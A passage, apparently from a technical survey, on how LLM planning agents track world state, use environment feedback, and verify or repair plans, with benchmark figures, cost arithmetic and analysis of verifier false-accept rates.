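Foresight was also most effective at removing the mildest latent failures. The number of GPT-5.4 plans whose latent failures were all reversible fell from 32 to 3, while the number with at least one irreversible failure fell from 24 to 14.

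### Keeping the record in the model's own text

In foresight, the model that plans also tracks the state. *StateAct* (Rozanov and Rei, 2024) applies the same idea to an agent that acts one step at a time. Before each action, the agent writes its goal, its location, what it is carrying and which places it has visited. With this method, GPT-3.5 completed 77% of 134 household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, compared with 64% using ReAct, an earlier method in which the agent writes a free-form thought before acting.

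To check the agent's record, Rozanov and Rei wrote a program that updated a separate record whenever the environment accepted an action. The two records matched 88% of the time.

Most of the improvement on household tasks doesn't come from the record, though. In a separate comparison averaged over several open models, adding only the state to ReAct left success at 58%. Adding only the goal raised it to 65%, and adding both raised it to 66%. On crafting tasks based on Minecraft, adding the state alone raised success from 23% to 34%. The record may have helped more there because crafting depends on what is in the inventory. In online shopping, adding the state alone lowered success from 26% to 18%.

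A record of the state also has to affect which action the model chooses. *ReflAct* (2025) tested this with Llama-3.1-8B on household tasks, science experiments and text adventures. Agents that only stated their current state or goal did worse than ReAct, while agents that considered how the state related to the goal did better. Foresight similarly requires the model to check the next action against the state, which is more demanding than describing it.

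### Keeping the record in a separate memory

*Statler* (Yoneda, Fang and colleagues, 2023) uses a second model to maintain the record. The first model, the reader, takes the user's request and the current record and writes code for a robot arm. When an action changes the world, the code calls the second model, the writer, which produces a new record and saves it outside both models' prompts.

In one set of tests, the robot couldn't see whether blocks were clean or dirty. A dirty block contaminates any clean block it touches, and a disinfecting box cleans whatever the robot puts in it. Some requests, such as to collect all the clean blocks, depended on what had happened earlier. Statler handled 15 of 23 such requests correctly, while the same kind of planner without a record handled 1 of 20. Similar contamination caused latent failures in the kitchen, but Statler's record includes it.

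In a trial on a real robot, the robot had covered a yellow block with a black cup and then had to move the block. Statler removed the cup first. The planner without a record skipped this prerequisite and tried to take the hidden block, and the vision system directed the arm to a toy wheel with some yellow on it.

Whether the record needs its own model is less clear. With one model doing both jobs, the robot completed 8, 7 and 10 of 20 episodes in the three test domains, compared with 10, 8 and 11 with separate models. Yoneda and colleagues describe the separate design as consistently better, but a difference of one or two episodes is weak evidence. All these results come from GPT-3-era models.

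More recent work finds that agents often make poor use of an accurate record that someone else maintains. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, tested agents on procurement projects with 15 interdependent steps, such as selecting a vendor before placing an order. The user asks for steps out of order, cancels some and reopens others. An episode succeeds only if the agent makes no errors, which include carrying out a step before its prerequisites, repeating finished work and omitting an eligible step.

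| How the state reaches the agent | Successful episodes, Qwen3-235B without reasoning at each turn |
|---|---|
| Conversation history only | 38% |
| Exact checklist of every step's status | 55% |
| Instruction for this turn, such as "blocked" or "execute now" | 84% |
| The same instruction, with a program that refuses forbidden actions | 98% |

In one episode, the agent noted that the checklist already marked a step as done and then ordered the work again. The agent's own unverified record worked better than the accurate checklist. Similarly, supplying the true stage in StageIF barely improved the agents' reports. Reasoning at each turn narrowed the differences for the 235B model, so these results matter most for planners that don't reason at each turn.

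The instructions and the refusals both depend on how a model interprets the project brief. If that model misses a prerequisite, the program will allow the step too early. The approach also suits some tasks better than others. On a benchmark where the agent had to recognize from ordinary text when an action was due, Zhang, Kweon and Han found that showing the agent the record worked at least as well as enforcing it.

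### Reading the state from the environment

An agent that acts step by step can replace its predictions with observations. ReAct gives the agent the result of each action before it reasons about the next, and Inner Monologue adds feedback from the environment to the planner's prompt. Lu and colleagues ran both on GPT-5.4, and the kitchen's executor supplied the updated state after every step.

| Method | Feedback from the kitchen | Immediate failures per plan | Latent failures per plan | Clean plans |
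|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No | 1.75 | 1.11 | 13% |
| Examples of latent failures | No | 1.06 | 0.64 | 32% |
| Counterfactual foresight | No | 0.47 | 0.34 | 54% |
| ProgPrompt | No | 2.64 | 1.83 | 19% |
| Inner Monologue | Yes | 0.28 | 1.91 | 15% |
| ReAct | Yes | 0.06 | 1.98 | 10% |

Feedback nearly eliminated immediate failures because the executor reports a failed precondition at once, and the agent can correct it. But cracking a dirty egg triggers no error, so the agent gets no warning.

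This explains why feedback didn't reduce latent failures, but not why they rose by more than 70%. Lu and colleagues attribute the increase to the extra actions that agents take when they replan, because contamination can spread each time an agent picks something up or puts it down. They didn't test this explanation, for example by comparing runs with the same number of actions. They also didn't combine step-by-step feedback with the safety checks from the foresight prompt. The ablation suggests that the two might work well together, because they address different failures.

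ProgPrompt checks the environment only where the plan tells it to. Singh, Blukis and colleagues (2022), in *ProgPrompt*, have the model write its plan as a program, with assertions that test preconditions and a recovery action for each test that fails. In their notation, the missing step in the milk plan would look like this:

```
assert('fridge' is 'opened')
    else: open('fridge')
grab('milk')
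```

The same plan then works whether or not someone has left the fridge open. In a simulated household, assertions raised GPT-3's success rate from 28% to 34%, and from 18% to 30% when the programs had no explanatory comments. They hardly changed the share of actions the agent could carry out, which went from 82% to 84% with comments and from 68% to 65% without. These figures come from only 10 tasks with five runs each.

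The model still has to generate each assertion, so a planner that omits a prerequisite may also omit the test for it. Singh and colleagues report that an agent might find an object in a cabinet but have no step for opening the cabinet.

In the kitchen benchmark, ProgPrompt produced slightly more clean plans than the baseline (19 compared with 13), but the difference could be chance. It also had more failures per plan, because its faulty plans averaged about 5.5 failures each, compared with 3.3 for the baseline. Lu and colleagues ran ProgPrompt without access to the environment, so nothing could check its assertions during execution. The result is therefore weak evidence about how well the assertions work when a robot can test them.

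### The cost in tokens

Keeping a record requires the model to read and write more tokens, the units of text by which providers measure use. If the full state takes 300 tokens and the plan has 25 steps, writing the full state after every step takes 25 × 300 = 7,500 tokens. If the facts changed by each action take only 20 tokens to write, recording just the changes takes 25 × 20 = 500 tokens.

For an agent that calls the model at every step, rereading can cost more than writing. If every old record stays in the prompt, the model reads none at the first step, one at the second and 24 at the last. In total it reads

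(0 + 1 + … + 24) × 300 = 90,000 tokens

compared with 24 × 300 = 7,200 if the agent keeps only the latest record.

Writing only the changes to the state takes fewer tokens than writing the full state, but the model then has to look back to a fact's last change to find its current value. The same tradeoff arises in training. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) inserts the full state after each action in its training plans, and notes that earlier work inserted only the changes because long sequences can exhaust memory.

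Another option is to work out the state again from the beginning at every step. When Yoneda and colleagues tried this on the disinfection tasks, the prompt often exceeded the model's context limit, and the robot completed none of the 20 episodes.

A longer prompt doesn't always raise the total cost. StateAct's prompt was about twice as long as ReAct's, but it averaged 19.1 steps instead of 31.5, so the full set of household tasks cost about $8 with either method. Lu and colleagues estimate that foresight cost about 25 times less than step-by-step ReAct, because it writes the plan in one call. They don't say how much more it cost than the baseline, and for GPT-5.4 that difference would include the higher reasoning effort.

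Searching over possible futures takes even more computation. RAP uses a language model to predict the state after each candidate action and searches for a good sequence of actions. In the kitchen, tasks needed about 25 steps, but RAP produced only two or three per task after 50 search iterations.

### How an error in the record spreads

A false entry such as "fridge open" can lead to further false entries. It allows the test for taking the milk to pass, so the model also records that it is holding the milk, and the next steps rely on that too.

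In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) measured how agents respond when a note goes out of date. Their agents had to archive unlocked files without moving locked ones. Sometimes a background job reported that it had switched a file's lock, but not whether the file was now locked. An agent could always work out the lock's current state from its history, which stayed in the prompt.

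In 75 cases, the agent correctly wrote in its last note that a file was unlocked, and then an announced switch locked it. Qwen3-8B, acting without fresh reasoning, tried to move the locked file in 10 cases when its notes were removed and in 31 when they were kept. But when the agent had correctly noted that a file was locked and nothing had changed since, keeping the note reduced unsafe moves from 19 to 3.

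Reasoning before the action helped the agent account for the switch, but Qwen3-8B still tried to move the newly locked file in 21 of the 75 cases. In all 21, the same file had been switched earlier, so the agent may have confused the two events. In a later test, numbering the announcements cut unsafe moves from 26 to 13.

Fresh reasoning can also introduce an error. Mouseli and Moayedi gave an agent reasoning written for a history in which one file's lock was different, and the agent followed that reasoning despite contradictory evidence in its own history. Replacing the model's own reasoning with an accurate table of every file's state didn't produce the same benefit. These models were small, and larger ones may handle both written reasoning and tables better.

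*Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) calls this kind of error "state drift": the agent acts on an old version of a fact even though the update is in its prompt. Better retrieval can't fix it, because the agent already has the information. A developer can instead require the agent to check a fact against the latest events just before taking an action that depends on it.

It also helps to control what enters the record. In the procurement tests, a step was marked "done" only when the system issued a receipt for it, not when the agent said it had finished. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) similarly keeps the record outside the agent and adds only facts that a separate check has confirmed in the environment. For the robot at the stuck fridge, the entry "fridge open" should come from a sensor or camera after the pull, since the command to open the door shows only that the robot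 tried.

Where no such check exists, two models can each report the state from the same observation. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) has a program compare the two reports and send any conflicting entries back to both models for revision. This method needs neither the true state nor another model as a judge, but it misses any mistake that both models make, such as reading a closed door in a dark image as open.

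## Reducing the error by verifying and repairing the plan

Even when GPT-5.4 tracked the state and checked for hazards as it planned, 46% of its kitchen plans contained a failure. A developer can try to remove the remaining errors by having the finished plan checked and repaired. An external program, the planner itself or another language model can do the checking. Alternatively, a classical planner can write the plan from a formal translation of the task.

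### The loop

1. Generate a complete plan.
2. Test each step's preconditions, and then the goal, with the checking procedure for written plans.
3. Accept the plan if it passes.
4. If it fails, send the planner the step number and the exact unmet fact, and ask for a repair that leaves the rest of the plan alone.
5. Check the whole plan again, because a repair can cause a new failure.
6. After a fixed number of rounds, stop and report that no plan has passed.

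The iron-pickaxe plan needs three repairs if the checker stops at the first violation.

| Check | Result | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Step 9, smelt 3 ingots: no furnace | Insert "make a furnace" |
| 2 | Step 9, make a furnace: needs 8 cobblestone, has 0 | Insert "mine 8 cobblestone" |
| 3 | Step 12, make an iron pickaxe: needs 2 sticks, has 0 | Insert "make 4 sticks" |
| 4 | All preconditions and the goal hold | None |

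The first repair causes the second failure because a furnace has its own prerequisites. With a limit of two repairs, the system would abandon the plan when it was one step short. If the system could not abandon a plan, it would eventually have to run one that had failed verification.

It also helps to limit what the model may change. In *Robust Asynchronous Planning via Auto-Formalization*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested kitchen schedules that had to change during execution, for example because of a new delivery. When four models rewrote the full specification after each change, an average of 46.1% of the schedules were correct. When the models updated only the affected constraints and a program kept finished and running steps fixed, the average was 84.5%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved from 3.6% to 83.6%, but Gemini 3 Flash only from 83.6% to 85.7%. This is indirect evidence about repairing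 skipped prerequisites, because the models were responding to new events, not correcting their own mistakes.

### An external program as the checker

Kambhampati and colleagues proposed this division of work in 2024 under the name LLM-Modulo. The language model suggests plans, and external critics, such as a plan validator, test them and return the errors. CAPE, a 2023 method for robots, prompts the model for a corrective action when an action fails because of an unmet precondition.

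The verify-and-repair loop returns either a valid plan or none if the checker's rules match the world. When the rules are incomplete, however, repairs can make the checker's approval less reliable. In the kitchen, half of GPT-5.4's baseline plans that passed the precondition checks also had no latent failures. With ReAct's feedback, at least 94 of 100 plans would pass the same checks, but only about a tenth of those had no latent failures.

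A loop that repairs finished plans might do better than step-by-step feedback, but it too removes only the errors that the checker can detect.

### The planner as its own critic

Early tests of self-critique were discouraging. In 2023, Valmeekam and colleagues found that GPT-4 approved most of the faulty block-stacking plans it had written, and that the loop of writing, checking and revising plans worked much better when VAL did the checking.

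Lu and colleagues tested newer models with Self-Refine, a method in which a model revises its own draft. After writing a kitchen plan, the model received a checklist of possible errors, such as grabbing an object with full hands, and returned a corrected plan. It revised the plan only once, without feedback from the kitchen.

| Model | Plans with any failure | Plans with an immediate failure | Plans with a latent failure | Failures per plan |
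|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87% → 65% | 74% → 63% | 56% → 14% | 2.86 → 1.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89% → 56% | 85% → 47% | 29% → 16% | 3.70 → 2.16 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83% → 73% | 66% → 68% | 32% → 29% | 2.47 → 3.01 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 99% → 98% | 96% → 97% | 48% → 42% | 6.54 → 7.10 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% → 99% | 99% → 98% | 52% → 46% | 6.53 → 6.76 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 99% → 99% | 99% → 99% | 46% → 39% | 6.15 → 5.72 |

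The gains for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 are large, so the early results no longer justify dismissing self-critique altogether. But the two sets of tests measured different abilities, since GPT-4 had to decide whether a plan was valid, while the kitchen models only had to improve a draft. Claude Opus 4.6 still returned a faulty plan more than half the time after its own review, so a model's review of its own plan is a poor reason to accept the plan.

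Like the foresight prompt, the checklist specified what to look for, such as whether the stove, oven and water were off at the end. Across all six models, the number of plans with only reversible latent failures, such as an appliance left on, fell from 76 to 8 out of 600. The number with an irreversible failure hardly changed, from 187 to 178, because increases in three other models largely offset the improvements in GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

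Lu and colleagues suggest that the weaker models could not reason well enough to criticize themselves reliably. As with foresight, the prompt may have contributed, since it required the models to return the corrected plan without any reasoning.

Foresight helped DeepSeek V3.2, again the fairest comparison, much more than self-critique did. With foresight, 74% of its plans had a failure, compared with 98% with self-critique. For GPT-5.4, self-critique did little better than adding examples of latent failures to the original prompt, which takes only one call. Self-critique gave 35% clean plans, and the examples gave 32%.

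The *Agent Planning Benchmark* compared self-critique with a separate critic on six open models. Some runs also included the benchmark's list of six error types. The table gives the range of changes in the share of correct answers, in percentage points.

| Critic | Error list supplied | Whole plans | Next-action predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | +12.7 to +29.3 | −16.7 to 0 |
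| The model itself | No | −4.7 to +6.7 | −11.3 to +0.7 |
| Separate critic | Yes | +25.3 to +38.0 | +0.7 to +9.3 |
| Separate critic | No | +3.3 to +26.7 | 0 to +8.0 |

An error list helped a great deal with whole plans, but the benchmark's judge uses the same error types, so some revisions may have done more to satisfy the judge than to improve the plan. Self-critique usually made next-action predictions worse. The paper attributes this to over-correction, in which a model replaces a sound action with a worse one.

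Simple arithmetic shows why over-correction does more damage there. Let v be the share of answers that are valid before the review, b the share of valid answers that the review breaks, and f the share of faulty answers that it fixes. The valid share afterwards is

v′ = v(1 − b) + (1 − v)f

The review helps only if (1 − v)f > vb, or f/b > v/(1 − v), where v is the share of outputs that were correct before review, f is the share of wrong outputs it fixes, and b is the share of correct outputs it breaks. InternVL3.5-241B began with 22% correct whole plans, so f had to exceed about 0.3 times b. It began with 79% correct next-action predictions, so there f had to exceed about 3.8 times b. If the review broke 10% of those correct predictions, it would have to fix about 38% of the wrong ones to break even. The more accurate the planner is, the more important it is to repair only plans that a reliable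 check has rejected.

### Translation for a classical planner

A classical planner can't skip a precondition that is in its model of the task. LLM+P, a 2023 method, therefore has the language model translate the task into PDDL and a classical planner find the plan. When Lu and colleagues tried this with GPT-5.4, the planning stage failed on all 100 kitchen tasks. They attribute this to implicit constraints in the kitchen that the translation couldn't capture, but leaving out a precondition makes a problem easier to solve. Planning can fail if the translation omits a starting fact, such as that the agent's hands are empty, or if it contains a contradiction or a syntax error. Lu and colleagues don't report how often each of these occurred.

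In a June 2026 study, Zhang, Yin and colleagues examined translations more closely, using 600 scheduling tasks of 5 to 100 steps. Each task stated how long every step takes and which steps must come before others, and the goal was the shortest schedule. Four models either wrote the schedule directly or translated the task for a solver. One translation used PDDL2.1, a version of PDDL with durations. The other was a plain list of steps, durations and dependencies for CP-SAT, a program that solves scheduling constraints.

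| Measure | Direct plan | PDDL2.1 translation | CP-SAT translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct plans | 39.3% | 5.2% | 94.2% |
| Stated dependencies included | 61.1% | 10.4% | 99.2% |
| Correct total time | 40.8% | 45.0% | 98.3% |

The PDDL2.1 route often gave the right total time for a plan with the wrong structure, so a plausible answer from the solver was weak evidence that the translation was complete. The models could rewrite a translation up to three times if the solver reported an error. But a missing dependency doesn't cause an error, because the solver just solves the easier problem it is given.

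One of the study's diagnostics probably overstates the flaws in the PDDL translations. It counts the goal as incomplete in 99.5% of them, but the goal in the paper's own example requires every step, using a second set of names.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the models had misunderstood the tasks or just had trouble writing PDDL. They asked the models for a plain list of steps, durations and dependencies, and had a program convert it to PDDL2.1. Accuracy rose from 0.1% to 79.3% on a subset of the tasks. With a perfect list it was 83.9%, so most of the remaining errors arose after the model had written its list. The paper's text gives lower figures than its table for some runs, but both show a very large improvement. Developers who want to use a classical planner should therefore let a program write as much of the PDDL as possible.

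The CP-SAT translation did well on tasks that stated every dependency. But neither it nor the models that planned directly solved any of 10 tasks from Robotouille, a kitchen simulator that also tracks the robot's hand and location. Many of their plans failed at the first step or two because they did not ensure that the robot's hand was empty or that the robot was at the right table. The PDDL2.1 translation can represent such facts and solved 17.5% of the tasks, though it often put objects at the wrong station.

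The researchers then built a benchmark without these physical details, and the CP-SAT translation scored 98.8% on it. That is a good result for scheduling, but the benchmark excludes the errors that were most common in Lu and colleagues' kitchen, such as grabbing an egg while already holding a bowl.

### A language model as the checker

*VerifyLLM* (Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) uses a language model to check a robot's plan before execution. The model first translates the task into linear temporal logic. It then examines each step of the plan alongside up to five steps on either side, and can delete a step, move it or add a missing prerequisite. In the paper's tea example, it adds a tea-bag step before the pouring step and removes a second "pour tea" step.

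The test used household plans from very small models (0.5 to 3 billion parameters) and compared them with reference plans instead of running them. With Claude as the checker, order errors fell from 16.48 to 9.47 per plan, but missing actions fell only from 10.28 to 10.17. With a small Llama model as the checker, missing actions rose to 11.18.

Even the improvement in order is doubtful. The paper's formula for order errors equals the plan's length minus the number of steps that match the reference at the same position. Deleting a repeated step at the end of a plan therefore removes an "order error" without reordering anything. The number of distinct unnecessary actions fell by less than one per plan, which is consistent with the checker mostly deleting repetitions. A separate score for similarity to the reference rose from 0.07 to 0.18, so the checker probably made some other improvements.

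Removing the logic translation raised order errors only from 9.47 to 9.80. The formula for the tea example may explain why, since it requires heating water, adding tea and serving to happen eventually, but in no particular order. The checker is also limited by its window. At step 10 of the iron-pickaxe plan, it would see the steps that use up the sticks but not step 3, which made them, so it couldn't tell how many were left.

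The *Agent Planning Benchmark* has stronger evidence because it ran the repaired plans. Three models each wrote plans for 200 tasks from ToolSandbox, a test of tool use in conversation, and 200 from τ²-bench. Gemini 3 Pro graded each plan, marked the types of error in it and explained the grade. The model that wrote the plan then revised it once, and the same kind of agent carried out both versions.

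| Benchmark | Model | Plans judged correct | Result when executed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolSandbox | GPT-4o | 61.5% → 84.5% | 79.2 → 83.3 |
| ToolSandbox | Qwen3-VL-235B | 75.5% → 88.0% | 79.1 → 84.6 |
| ToolSandbox | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.5% → 92.0% | 86.0 → 89.4 |
| τ²-bench | GPT-4o | 35.0% → 65.5% | 0.56 → 0.63 |
| τ²-bench | Qwen3-VL-235B | 32.5% → 62.5% | 0.58 → 0.61 |
| τ²-bench | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.0% → 83.5% | 0.62 → 0.69 |

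The ToolSandbox results are scores from 0 to 100 for similarity to a reference run, and the τ²-bench results are average rewards. All six results improved, but by much less than the judged quality of the plans. On τ²-bench, the share of plans judged correct rose by 30 to 40 percentage points, while the average reward rose by only 0.03 to 0.07. One possible reason is that agents can correct a faulty plan as they go, so repairing it beforehand makes less difference. Another is that the revisions followed the critic's comments, which would raise the plans' grades if the same critic scored them again.

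The critic was also instructed not to leak hidden supervision, which suggests it had information about the right solution. A critic in ordinary use wouldn't have that information, so the gains might be smaller.

### What a verifier is worth

A verifier can make two kinds of mistake. Let v be the share of plans that are valid, a the share of faulty plans that the verifier accepts, and r the share of valid plans that it rejects. Out of all plans, v(1 − r) are valid and accepted, and (1 − v)a are faulty and accepted. The valid share among accepted plans is therefore

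v(1 − r) / (v(1 − r) + (1 − v)a)

GPT-5.4's baseline in the kitchen was v = 13%. With a hypothetical verifier that has a = 20% and r = 5%, the share of accepted plans that are valid would be 0.1235/(0.1235 + 0.174), or about 42%. The verifier would catch four out of five faulty plans but still pass more faulty plans than valid ones, because most of the plans it checks are faulty.

Eliminating false rejections would raise the valid share of accepted plans only to 43%. For that share to reach 90%, a would have to fall to about 1.6%. Improving the planner also helps. If v were 54%, GPT-5.4's share of clean plans with foresight, about 85% of the plans the original verifier accepted would be valid.

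More attempts don't improve this percentage if each new plan is no better than the last. The table shows the results when the system keeps generating new plans and returns the first one that passes, with v = 13%, a = 20% and r = 5%.

| Maximum rounds | Returns a valid plan | Returns a faulty plan | Gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 17% | 70% |
| 5 | 34% | 48% | 17% |
| 10 | 40% | 57% | 3% |

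Soh and Lim (2026), in *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models*, analyze this kind of loop for models that turn images and instructions into robot movements. They prove that the chance of returning a faulty plan is at most the number of rounds times the false-accept rate. With five rounds, a false-accept rate of 20% gives a limit of 100%, which guarantees nothing, while a rate of 1% gives a limit of 5%. At the 1% rate, with v = 13% and r = 5%, the system would return a faulty plan about 3% of the time and a valid one 47% of the time. This low error rate depends on the system being able to give up, which it would do in the other half of cases.

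Their other main result concerns long plans. If a planner gets each step right 98% of the time, independently of the others, only 1.8% of its 200-step plans are valid. Even with a perfect verifier, it would need about 130 fresh attempts for a 90% chance of finding a valid one. For 400 steps, it would need about 7,400. But if feedback doubled the chance of a valid plan in each round, that chance would approach 100% after about 6 rounds for 200 steps and 12 for 400. For long tasks, the verifier therefore has to help the planner improve its next plan as well as reject bad ones, which is the reason for returning the exact unmet precondition.

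Soh and Lim assume a limit on the verifier's chance of accepting a faulty plan, whatever the plan and the history. A verifier with a missing rule doesn't meet this assumption, because it accepts every plan whose only fault is breaking that rule, and checking the plan again gives the same result.

### Preconditions missing from the verifier

Every design in this section depends on which preconditions its checker represents. A symbolic checker uses the preconditions someone wrote down, a classical planner uses those in the translation it receives, and a language model uses those it recalls while processing the plan.

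Reference models also have gaps. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, the steps for a chocolate cake include preheating the oven, greasing the pans and baking, but the stated constraints don't require the oven or the pans to be ready before baking. GPT-5-mini added both requirements to its PDDL translation, which lengthened the schedule from 53 minutes to 62. Zhang and colleagues counted them as errors under the benchmark's rules, but a cook would probably call them prerequisites, and a checker for a real kitchen would need them.

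A language model can also help fill such gaps. Bachner and Gamliel (2025), in *Enhancing Cognitive Robotics with Commonsense through LLM-Generated Preconditions and Subgoals*, deleted the action that starts a microwave from a model of a soup-heating task. A classical planner reported that it couldn't solve the task, but not why. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly identified the missing action and the precondition that no remaining action could satisfy. In another example, classical planners produced plans that fetched a beer but left the fridge open, because the goal didn't mention the door. The language model added a step to close it. When the researchers made a closed fridge an optional goal, the classical planners included the step too.

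However, the plan that Claude suggested for the soup has the robot open the microwave, put the soup in, turn the microwave on, wait, take the soup out and then close the door, so the microwave would run with its door open. The plan also has no step that carries the soup back to the kitchen counter, as the goal requires. Bachner and Gamliel still describe the plan as complete and correct. Their system would use a classical planner to write the final plan, but that planner would close the door first only if the repaired model made a closed door a precondition, and the list of missing preconditions didn't include it.

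These single examples show that a model can find one gap and overlook another in the same task, but they don't show how often models leave out preconditions. The system stores each repair and reuses it when the same problem recurs, so an incomplete repair would persist until someone noticed it.

The risk is greatest when the same model writes both the plan and the preconditions. Suppose a planner overlooks a certain kind of prerequisite 10% of the time, and so does whoever writes the preconditions for the checker. If the omissions are independent, the error goes undetected in 1% of cases. If both always overlook the same prerequisites, it goes undetected in 10% of cases, and the check catches none of these errors.

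Using a different model to write the checker may reduce the overlap between the checker's omissions and the planner's errors, but two models trained on similar recipes may both leave out the need to open the fridge door. A developer can measure the overlap on tasks that already have a trusted executor. The checker's model writes preconditions for each action without seeing the executor's rules, and a program lists the rules the model left out. The developer then counts how many of the planner's violations involve those rules, since the checker would miss these violations.
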